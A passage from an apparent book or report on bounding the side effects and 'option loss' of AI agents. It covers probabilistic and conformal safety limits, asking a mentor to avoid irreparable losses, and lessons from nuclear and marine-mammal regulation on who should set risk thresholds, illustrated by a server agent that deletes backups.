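Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, give a formal version of the probability limit for repeated decisions. In each round, a program receives some information, such as a patient's test results, and chooses a dose. It then observes a reward and a cost *C*, such as how well the drug worked and how toxic it was. Most earlier methods keep the expected cost below a threshold τ. Dragazis and Pacchiano instead require, in every round, that

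P(*C* ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the accepted chance of exceeding the threshold.

In their model, a larger dose raises both the average cost and its variability. Let *g* be the effective size of the dose, from 0 to 1, *c* the average cost of a full dose, and κ a bound on how widely the cost of a full dose varies. They prove that a dose meets the requirement if

*g* × (*c* + κ√(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ τ.

The second term in the brackets is the safety margin. It grows slowly as δ falls, so lowering δ from 5% to 1% increases the margin by only about a quarter.

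On the server, suppose *g* is the share of old files that the agent deletes at once. Deleting all of them causes an average loss of 0.2, κ is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.3. A limit on expected loss lets the agent delete everything, since 0.2 is below 0.3. But if the loss is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, it will exceed the threshold about 16% of the time. With δ at 1%, the margin for deleting everything is about 0.3, so the agent may delete only about 60% of the files.

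*c* is unknown at the start, so the program calculates a range of plausible values from past rounds and uses the value that restricts the dose most. This range accounts for uncertainty about the average, and the margin with δ separately accounts for chance variation in the outcome.

In simulations with artificial data, the new method exceeded the threshold in 0.02% of rounds, while an older method that limited expected cost exceeded it in 13% to 24%, depending on the threshold. The older method was working as designed, since its limit allowed such rounds. The tests don't show how much reward is lost under the stricter limit, because Dragazis and Pacchiano compare their method with the best policy under that same limit.

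The formula is less useful for losses that are all or nothing. If the loss can be anything from 0 to 1 and the designer knows nothing else about it, κ has to be 0.5. With δ at 1%, the margin is then about 1.5, which is more than the largest possible loss. With a threshold of 0.1, the agent could never use a *g* above about 0.07. The method also assumes that doses can be as small as necessary and that a dose of zero is always safe, but some actions, such as deleting the last backup, can't be scaled down.

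### Adjusting the limit after each failure

The methods above all need a bound on the error of some model. Conformal decision theory, which Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Conformal Decision Theory* (2023), does without one. It changes a setting after every decision, according to how much harm the decision turned out to cause. The rule is

λ<sub>next</sub> = λ + η(ε − loss).

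Here λ is the setting, and a higher value means less caution. The loss lies between 0 and 1, ε is the target for the average loss, and η determines how quickly the setting changes.

For the server, λ can be the limit itself, in units of one compressed folder. Suppose the company keeps an off-site copy of everything, so staff can repair any mistake, and they notice each mistake in the week it happens. The loss is 1 in a week when the agent deletes a file that someone needs and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.1 and η = 10, a week without a mistake raises the limit by 10 × 0.1 = 1, and a week with one lowers it by 10 × 0.9 = 9. The agent follows the careful plan when the limit is at least 5 units and waits when it is lower.

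| Week | Limit | What the agent does | Loss | Next limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Careful plan | 0 | 11 |
| 2 | 11 | Careful plan | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | Waits | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | Waits | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | Waits | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | 5 | Careful plan | 0 | 6 |

The guarantee follows from adding up the changes. After *t* weeks, the average loss is exactly

ε + (first limit − current limit) ÷ (η*t*).

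After six weeks this gives 0.1 + (10 − 6) ÷ 60, or about 0.167, which is one mistake in six weeks. The average can't stay far above the target, because the limit would have to keep falling. Once the limit is at 4 units or less, the agent waits, no mistakes happen and the limit rises again.

Lekeufack and colleagues call a set of decision rules "eventually safe" if there is a setting λ<sub>safe</sub> at or below which the average loss over any *K* steps is no greater than the target. If the first setting is no lower than λ<sub>safe</sub> − η, then from step *K* onwards the average loss is at most

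ε + ((λ<sub>first</sub> − λ<sub>safe</sub>) ÷ η + *K*) ÷ *t*.

On the server λ<sub>safe</sub> is 4 and *K* is 1, so the bound is 0.1 + 1.6 ÷ *t*, which is 0.2 after 16 weeks and 0.11 after 160. The bound holds for any sequence of events, even one that an opponent has chosen, so it doesn't require an accurate model or past weeks that resemble future ones. However, someone must observe every loss, and the bound doesn't guarantee that the agent will do any useful work. Overman and Bayati applied the same kind of rule to the weight of a penalty modelled on attainable utility.

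The method works well when mistakes do little lasting harm, such as when a robot misses an item on a conveyor belt. In one of Lekeufack and colleagues' simulations, a robot picked items off a belt that sped up or slowed down to keep failed grasps at 5%. The average failure rate stayed within that target while the robot picked up many items.

A robot can meet a target for its average distance from people and still hit someone. Lekeufack and colleagues used recorded pedestrian movements to test a robot crossing a busy square, with a target of staying at least 2 metres from the nearest person on average. At the slowest rate of adjustment, the robot averaged 3.3 metres but still collided with someone. At the three faster rates, it had no collisions. The target allowed the collision because the robot could offset it by keeping well away from people the rest of the time.

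### Losses that nobody can repair

Without the off-site copy, the same rule is dangerous for the server. If the first 30 weeks pass without a mistake, the limit rises from 10 to 40, and in week 31 the agent deletes every backup. The rule lowers the limit to 31 only afterwards, when the backups can't be recovered. It allows more side effects after a run of good weeks because it is designed to keep failures near a target rate above zero.

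The guarantee doesn't help, whichever way the company counts the loss. If every week with a missing record counts as a failure, waiting no longer prevents failures once the backups are gone, so the decision rules are not eventually safe and the theorem doesn't apply. If only the week of the deletion counts, the average after 100 weeks is 0.01, which is well within the target even though nobody can restore a record.

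Another problem is that people may not notice a lost option until they need it. If nobody tries to restore a deleted record for half a year, the rule counts half a year without mistakes and keeps raising the limit. Regular practice restorations would reveal the loss sooner, but still only after the deletion.

Lekeufack and colleagues also describe a version that uses test cases to set λ before the agent starts. With *n* cases, it chooses the least cautious setting at which the average loss is at most ε − (1 − ε) ÷ *n*. For a target of 5% and 100 tests, that allows four failures. The company can run the tests on a copy of the server, so the failures do no real harm. The guarantee then covers the expected loss in the next case, provided that this case resembles the tests and that less caution never reduces the loss. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), which calibrates on data from a policy already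 known to be safe, has a similar restriction. Its guarantee holds on average over situations, and the method may need recalibrating if the situations change.

If a loss is irreparable, the chance of never suffering it is what matters. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, calculate this by multiplying the chances of getting through each round. The product can be low even when the average chance of loss per round is also low. Suppose the chance of destroying the backups is 1/2 in the first week, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on. Over 99 weeks the average weekly chance is only about 4%, and it keeps falling towards zero as the weeks go on. The chance that the backups survive all 99 weeks is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 99/100, which is 1%.

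Learning by trial and error is therefore unsuitable here, so Plaut and colleagues let the agent ask a mentor instead. They prove that, in general, any agent either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, an agent can eventually do about as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent asks unless its situation is close to one it has already asked about. This rule also suits a verifier, because its estimate of *e* is least reliable in unfamiliar situations.

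A limit on the total probability of an irreparable loss can be extremely hard to verify. Suppose the company accepts a 1% chance of losing the backups over 200 weekly runs. If that chance is divided equally, each run is allowed 0.00005. If each run takes 100 steps, *e* has to be at most 0.0000005, or one error in two million steps.

Making the loss impossible is easier than proving that it is this unlikely. If the company keeps one copy that the agent has no permission to delete, the chance that the agent deletes it is zero as long as the permissions hold. This also simplifies the mathematics. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that when a model gives only ranges of probabilities but specifies whether each transition is possible, checking it reduces to checking an ordinary Markov decision process.

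## Who may set the limit, and on what grounds

A verifier can prove that a plan's option loss is at most 0.05, but no proof shows that 0.05 is the right limit. Whoever sets the limit needs both good reasons for the number and the authority to impose it. An engineer may have good reasons for choosing 0.05 but no right to impose it on the customers whose records are at risk, while a regulator with that right may choose a number for bad reasons.

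Regulators in other fields have had to justify numerical limits for decades. In the United States, they based the safety goals for nuclear power on the risks people already face, but the limit on accidental deaths of marine mammals on the population that must remain.

### A small share of existing risk

US law requires "adequate protection" of the public from nuclear power, but Congress let regulators decide what that means. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began work on explicit numbers after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, according to its *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025). An advisory committee proposed trial limits in 1980. The NRC then held workshops with industry, universities and public interest groups, published a draft for comment, and evaluated a revised version for two years before adopting the final goals in 1986.

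The goals include two numerical objectives. For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. If other accidents kill one person in 2,000 each year, the limit under the first objective is an annual risk of one in two million.

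The NRC chose 0.1% by judgment rather than calculation. It considered the ratio low enough that people living or working near a plant would have no special concern about it, and added that a somewhat higher risk would not necessarily be significant. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, had suggested limiting an individual's risk of death to 1 in 100,000 per year, and Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute had suggested an upper bound of 1 in 10,000.

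The counterpart for option loss would be a rule that an AI system may add only a small percentage to the losses people already suffer. Suppose disk failures and staff mistakes lower the chance of restoring a record by 0.05 over a year. Under a 0.1% limit, the server agent could lower it by only another 0.00005. The careful plan, which deletes the oldest backups, lowers it by 0.1, or 2,000 times the limit. A verifier would also struggle to check such a limit, because over 200 steps it would need a world model with at most one error in eight million steps. To allow the careful plan, the company would have to raise the limit to 200%, letting the agent do twice as much damage to this task as all other causes together. By this measure, the plan is more harmful than its average loss of 0.025 suggests.

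This rule would need records of how often people fail at each later task for ordinary reasons. Governments have long collected figures on deaths by cause, but few organisations count failed attempts to restore a file. A company's own record would also be a poor standard, because a badly run company that loses four times as much as others would get four times the allowance. The NRC avoided this problem by comparing accident risk with the risks that Americans in general face.

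The comparison also fails when people depend on many systems at once. Few people live near more than one nuclear plant, but someone who relies on 1,000 AI systems, each adding 0.1% to their ordinary losses, would suffer twice those losses.

Another of the NRC's goals may be easier to adapt. Under this goal, the risk to society should be comparable to, or less than, the risk of generating electricity by viable competing technologies. For the server, the competing technology is a human administrator. If administrators who free the same amount of space cause an average loss of 0.03, the careful plan passes at 0.025 and the quick plan, which deletes every backup, fails at 0.2. A company could collect this data by reviewing past clean-ups. But if the agent does the job every week and the administrator did it once a year, the agent could pass every comparison and still cause far more loss in total.

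### Whose risk, and which risk

The NRC first proposed averaging the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles of a plant, and later reduced the distance to ten miles because most of the significant exposure would occur there. The size of the group also affects the average for option loss. Suppose the disk that the agent clears holds records for 1,000 of a company's 100,000 customers. If each of those 1,000 customers' chance of recovering a record falls by 0.5, the average loss is 0.5 among them but 0.005 among all customers.

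The risk of death near a plant is also hard to estimate, because it depends on how an accident unfolds and where the radiation goes. The NRC therefore proposed separate limits on earlier events, such as keeping the chance of a large core melt below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The final policy omitted that limit and instead proposed, for further study, keeping the chance of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million per year. The company could similarly limit the chance that the agent deletes the last copy of a record, which is easier to estimate than the chance that a customer later needs the record and cannot get it.

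The nuclear goals give the least guidance on the kind of harm closest to option loss. The advisers' 1980 report discussed the loss of an important aquifer or rich farmland, but proposed no limit because nobody had offered a sound rationale for one. The 1986 objectives cover only deaths, and a later NRC staff paper confirms that the goals do not address environmental considerations. A plant could therefore meet both objectives even if an accident made a region unusable, as long as everyone got out in time.

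### Working backwards from what must remain

The US Marine Mammal Protection Act limits how many whales, seals and other marine mammals people may kill by accident, mainly in fishing. Its target is an "optimum sustainable population", which means roughly a population at or above its most productive size. The limit, called potential biological removal, is the largest number of animals that people can remove, on top of natural deaths, while the population still reaches or stays at that target. Bettridge (2023), in *Guidelines for Preparing Stock Assessment Reports*, gives the formula:

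limit = *N*<sub>min</sub> × ½*R*<sub>max</sub> × *F*<sub>r</sub>.

*N*<sub>min</sub> is a cautious estimate of the population. It is the 20th percentile of the survey estimate, so there is about an 80% chance that the true number is higher. *R*<sub>max</sub> is the fastest rate at which the population could grow. Without better data, biologists use 4% a year for whales, dolphins and manatees, and 12% for seals and sea otters. *F*<sub>r</sub> is a recovery factor between 0.1 and 1. The default is 0.1 for endangered species and 0.5 for threatened or depleted populations and those of unknown status.

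The table applies the formula to a survey estimate of 10,000 dolphins. The survey error is the standard error divided by the estimate.

| Survey error | Status | *N*<sub>min</sub> | *F*<sub>r</sub> | Deaths allowed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Unknown | 8,464 | 0.5 | 85 |
| 0.8 | Unknown | 5,531 | 0.5 | 55 |
| 0.2 | Endangered | 8,464 | 0.1 | 17 |

A less precise survey lowers the limit, which gives the fishing industry a reason to support better surveys.

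Unlike the NRC's ratio, the values in this formula follow from a stated aim, which is that a population of unknown status should reach the target and stay there with 95% probability. In simulations, the 20th percentile was low enough to achieve this when the data had no serious problems and biologists surveyed the animals every four years. The researchers then tested less favourable conditions and lowered the recovery factor until the populations met the aim again. With surveys only every eight years, for example, a factor of 0.5 was enough.

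For option loss, the company would first decide how well people must still be able to do each later task. Suppose it wants the chance of restoring a record never to fall below 0.4. The chance is now 0.5, and after a loss, new backups raise it by 0.02 to 0.04 a week. Multiplying the lower figure by a safety factor of 0.5 gives an allowed loss of 0.01 a week. Each run of the careful plan lowers the chance by 0.1, to 0.4, so the agent may run it once every ten weeks. New backups restore the chance to 0.5 within five weeks. This schedule also prevents the gradual decline that occurs when the agent runs the careful plan every week.

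The company would need an estimate of the current chance of success, the uncertainty in that estimate, the speed of recovery and a list of everything else that affects the task. The list is needed because the wildlife limit covers deaths from all human causes, including collisions with ships, so one fishery can't treat it as its own allowance. The estimates also need updating. When a population survey is too old to rely on, Bettridge treats the limit as unknown, not zero. The company's limit would likewise be unknown if nobody had tried to restore a record for years.

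The comparison fails for anything that can't be replaced. Animal populations recover by breeding, but a customer's only copy of a record can't be recovered once it is lost, so its recovery rate is zero and the formula allows no loss at all. That limit is sensible for such a record but too strict for old files that nobody will miss. One dolphin can also replace another in the population, but recovering one customer's record doesn't help a customer who has lost a different one, so the floor of 0.4 would have to apply to each customer's records separately.

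Even for animals, the formula can give a misleading result when a population is shrinking because of disease or lack of food. It still allows some deaths, but the population may not recover even if deaths stay within the limit. Bettridge asks biologists to report the number with a warning in such cases. The server version has the same defect if disks are failing faster than staff can make new backups.

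Working backwards from what must remain suits option loss better than setting a ratio to existing losses. The aim is for people to remain able to do certain things, and a company can choose a floor for each of those things without national statistics on how often people fail. The ratio is still a useful check, because it shows whether the agent would become a major cause of loss.

### A ceiling and a target

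Both fields also use a stricter level below the limit. The NRC's advisers proposed an upper number above which they would not accept the risk and a lower one as the goal. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Under the National Marine Fisheries Service's *Marine mammals* rule, marine mammal deaths in commercial fishing count as insignificant at 10% of the limit.

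The company could set a ceiling of 0.1 and a target of 0.01 for average option loss. The careful plan passes because its loss of 0.025 is below the ceiling. Since that loss is still above the target, the company should ask whether it can reduce it at a reasonable cost, perhaps by copying the oldest backups to tape first. Once the loss is below 0.01, the company can stop looking for reductions. The agent can apply a penalty to losses between the two levels, because the ceiling prevents a high task score from justifying an unacceptable loss.

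All of these calculations depend on an earlier choice of what to protect. The NRC's advisers called setting the criteria a "predominantly social and political" task and treated estimating the risk as a separate, technical one. For marine mammals, the choice is now in dispute. A discussion draft by Representative Nick Begich of Alaska, published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2025), would rewrite the legal definition of the limit. According to The Independent (2025), it would lower the population goal from "maximum productivity" to the level needed to "support continued survival". A lower goal would allow more deaths even if every survey and growth rate stayed the same.

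### The developer's claim

The developer is the most obvious candidate to set the limit for an AI system, because the developer knows most about how the system works and how it fails. Turner and colleagues suggest a reading of the penalty weight that supports this claim. They write that the weight, loosely speaking, expresses the designer's beliefs about how far the reward function might be misspecified. A designer who is sure that the reward covers everything that matters can use a low weight, while one who suspects gaps should use a high one. If the weight only describes the likely errors in the developer's own work, the developer is well placed to choose it.

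But the probability of an error does not determine how much loss is acceptable. Suppose one developer sees a 1% chance that the reward leaves out something important, and the error would destroy 100,000 records. Another sees a 10% chance of an error that would destroy ten records. The expected losses are 1,000 records and one record, so the more confident developer needs the stricter limit. This reading also gives overconfident developers' systems the most freedom.

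Starr gave a different reason for trusting the nuclear industry. An accident that harms the public usually also wrecks an expensive plant, so protecting the investment may require more safety than the public would demand. He accepted that this reasoning has a gap, because some features, such as a containment building or a remote site, protect the public but not the plant. He wanted the NRC to set the criteria for those. The same gap exists on the server, where the company has its own reasons to protect its accounts but much less reason to protect a former customer's records.

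### The user's claim

A user knows things that a developer can't, such as which rug is valuable and which files are rubbish. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) lets a "designer" choose the tolerance. The designer is the person who arranges the agent's surroundings, usually the user rather than the developer. In one example, a robot dirties a rug by pushing a box across it. The robot provides samples of its planned behaviour, and the user estimates the side effects from them. If they exceed the user's tolerance, the user looks for a worthwhile change to the room, such as a protective sheet over the rug.

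The tolerance triggers a search for improvements but does not block the task. If no change brings the side effects within the tolerance, the method keeps the best arrangement it has found and the robot continues the task. The user also changes nothing if every change would be a greater burden than the side effects it prevents. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein restrict the method to side effects that are not critical to safety.

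They also surveyed people about what they would tolerate. They recruited 500 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk for a preliminary questionnaire, invited 300 of them to the main survey, and analysed 180 valid responses about a household robot and 180 about a self-driving car.

| Side effect | Share willing to tolerate it |
|---|---|
| Robot sprays water on the wall while cleaning the floor | 76.66% |
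| Car drives fast through potholes, giving a bumpy ride | 87.77% |
| Car brakes hard at stop signs | 57.22% |

On a scale from 1 to 5, the average tolerance was 3.06 for the robot and 3.17 for the car. About half the respondents said the side effects did not affect their trust. Another 34% for the robot and 43% for the car said they might lose trust if nobody fixed the problem over time. Most were also willing to help. Of those willing to use a protective sheet, 64% would pay $10 for it, and 62% would buy a $50 pothole sensor for the car.

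These results support letting users choose limits on side effects that they bear themselves, because people's tolerance clearly differs. A single limit that allowed hard braking would have suited 103 of the 180 respondents but not the other 77. However, a score of 3 out of 5 does not translate into a limit in any unit of option loss, and the respondents were describing how they expected to feel about a system they had not used.

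The survey also asked only about side effects on the users themselves. Someone who accepts a bumpy ride has not agreed to anything on behalf of a cyclist who has to swerve around the car. In the server example, the user is the company, and its tolerance for losing customer records is little evidence of what its customers would tolerate.

### When one person gains and another loses

Dollar amounts make the conflict clear. Suppose the quick plan is worth $10,000 to the company and the careful plan $7,000, in line with their task scores. The company has 1,000 customers, and each has a 1% chance of needing a lost record, so about ten will need one. The careful plan lowers the chance of restoring a record by 0.1, which adds one failure on average, and the quick plan lowers it by 0.5, which adds five. Each failure costs the customer $2,000, and the company pays $20 in compensation.

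| Plan | Value to company | Compensation | Customers' loss before compensation | Net value to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful plan | $7,000 | $20 | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| Quick plan | $10,000 | $100 | $10,000 | $0 |

The quick plan leaves the company $2,920 better off than the careful one, but everyone together $5,000 worse off. If the company chooses the limit, it has a reason to choose one high enough to allow the quick plan, even if it is neither malicious nor careless.

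One remedy is to make the company pay the full $2,000 for each failure. The quick plan would then be worth nothing to the company and the careful plan would be worth $5,000, so it would choose the careful plan even without a limit. This works only if the company can afford to pay, money can make up for the loss, and the customer can show that the agent caused it. A company that expects to go bankrupt after a large loss has less reason to prevent one.

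### The claim of those who lose options

The other remedy is to let the customers decide. They have the strongest moral claim, because they are the ones who lose options and nobody else knows as well what a record is worth to them. Koessler and colleagues mention the consent of affected people as one criterion organisations use to judge whether a risk is acceptable. Consent also helps with the differences in tolerance seen in the survey, since a customer who doesn't need old records can agree to their deletion.

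If every customer has a veto, however, almost no plan can go ahead. The careful plan also lowers the chance of restoring each record, so one refusal among 1,000 customers would stop it. Some of the affected people may be impossible to ask, such as next year's new customers or those the company can no longer reach. A customer could also refuse in the hope of being paid to agree.

A majority vote avoids these problems but can leave a minority with the entire loss. If 990 customers never use old records and ten depend on them, the 990 may vote for cheaper storage. The people who lose most therefore need their own limit that no vote can relax. The nuclear objectives separately protect the people nearest the plant, whatever the benefit to everyone else. Similarly, Koessler and colleagues note that US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter thresholds for vulnerable groups in places such as schools,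 hospitals and prisons.

Affected people can also take part without each having a veto. The NRC's workshops and public comment periods gave opponents of nuclear power a chance to influence the goals. But a company with a direct interest is more likely to have the time and knowledge to take part than a customer with one record at stake.

### The claim of public authorities

A government can weigh the interests of developers, users and the people affected, and voters can remove it. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators are ultimately "the most legitimate actors" to define risk thresholds. They argue that thresholds may align companies' conduct more closely with society's concerns, and that setting them in advance prevents motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable. The company that has already found the quick plan would struggle to judge impartially whether an average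 loss of 0.2 is too much.

Their thresholds apply to the risk of catastrophe from the most capable AI systems, such as a biological attack or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, rather than to option loss. For example, a threshold might limit how many percentage points a system may add to the probability of a given amount of economic damage. The quick plan would meet any such threshold, because deleting one company's backups is not a catastrophe. A chatbot that helps a terrorist build a weapon would violate one, yet it might pass a test of option loss that covers only the four server tasks. A number chosen to limit one kind of harm therefore can't be used for the other, but the argument about who should choose the number applies to both.

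Koessler and colleagues also warn that estimates of AI risk are unreliable and that a strict threshold gives companies an incentive to produce artificially low ones. A company could easily do this with option loss. If the authority allows an average loss of 0.1, the company can get the quick plan approved by dropping the restoration of lost records from its list of later tasks. The authority would therefore have to control the list as well as the limit.

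Whoever sets a threshold also has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safety measures should count, and how to treat uncertainty. For now, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, because evaluators can test capabilities more reliably than they can estimate risk. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a system needs extra safeguards.

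Public authorities can also be slow and lack local knowledge. The NRC took seven years, from 1979 to 1986, to agree on goals for one technology. No regulator could choose a limit for every server, and a uniform limit would be too strict for some and too loose for others. Authorities can also change their minds for political reasons, as the dispute over marine mammals shows. But when an authority changes a target publicly, people can at least challenge it, whereas a company can change a setting without telling anyone.

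### Who sets thresholds in late 2026

In practice, developers still choose most of the thresholds for advanced AI. In the 2024 Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 16 companies promised to define the points at which severe risks would become intolerable. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that, as of October 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework with capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and release controls.

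Governments have mostly set thresholds for the computing power used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶. Koessler and colleagues regard computing power as a very imperfect proxy for risk, useful as a first filter because it is easy to measure. Such a threshold determines which models need closer attention, but it doesn't set a limit on acceptable harm.

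The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lets each company that signs its safety chapter define its own criteria for accepting systemic risks. The company explains why the criteria are appropriate and applies them with a safety margin. The code requires the criteria to be measurable, normally as risk tiers based on what a model can do, but does not set the levels. Regulators can therefore question a company's reasoning, but they have not chosen a number to judge it against.

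The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, come closer to a general limit on harm. They require the remaining risk to be "acceptable" but give no figure, and they do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. None of these rules directly limits option loss. A company that runs an agent on its own server is still largely free to choose the limit, subject to its contracts and ordinary laws, such as those on data protection and record keeping.

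Researchers on guaranteed-safe AI would give the public more say in the choice. Dalrymple and colleagues favour collective deliberation on acceptable risk, and place the burden of proof on developers once a system passes certain risk or capability thresholds. If developers have to provide quantitative assessments, society can require a definite level of safety, such as a maximum yearly frequency for accidents of each size. The UK's Safeguarded AI programme still treats the legitimacy of such choices as an open problem.

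### Dividing the decision

No single party has both the knowledge and the right to make the whole decision, so they should share it. A public authority can set ceilings for losses that fall on outsiders, especially those that nobody can repair. The company can set a stricter limit for its own server, and a staff member can tighten it further for a particular job. Customers can agree to a higher loss on their own records but not on anyone else's. The developer measures the loss and adds the margin for error.

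When several limits apply, the strictest should take precedence. American wildlife law already works this way. If the Marine Mammal Protection Act and the Endangered Species Act allow different numbers of deaths for the same animals, the lower number applies.

In the server example, suppose the authority allows a drop of at most 0.15 in the chance of completing any task customers depend on. The careful plan lowers the chance of restoring a record by 0.1 and passes. The quick plan lowers it by 0.5 and fails. The third plan, which moves most files to slow storage, also fails because it lowers the chances of answering queries and restoring records by 0.2 each. If the company sets its own limit at 0.3, the authority's limit still rules out the quick and third plans. If the company chooses 0.05 instead, the agent has to wait or ask for an exception, even though the authority would have allowed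 the careful plan.

The authority does not have to calculate the option loss for every server. In 1987 the NRC's advisers recommended using the safety goals to judge whether the regulations were adequate, rather than to make decisions about individual plants. As part of this approach, they recommended estimating the risk at a sample of plants. The Commission supported the approach. An authority for AI agents could write a simple rule, such as requiring every customer record to have one copy that no agent has permission to delete. It could then measure option loss on a sample of servers that follow the rule, and tighten the rule if customers were still losing more than the ceiling allows.
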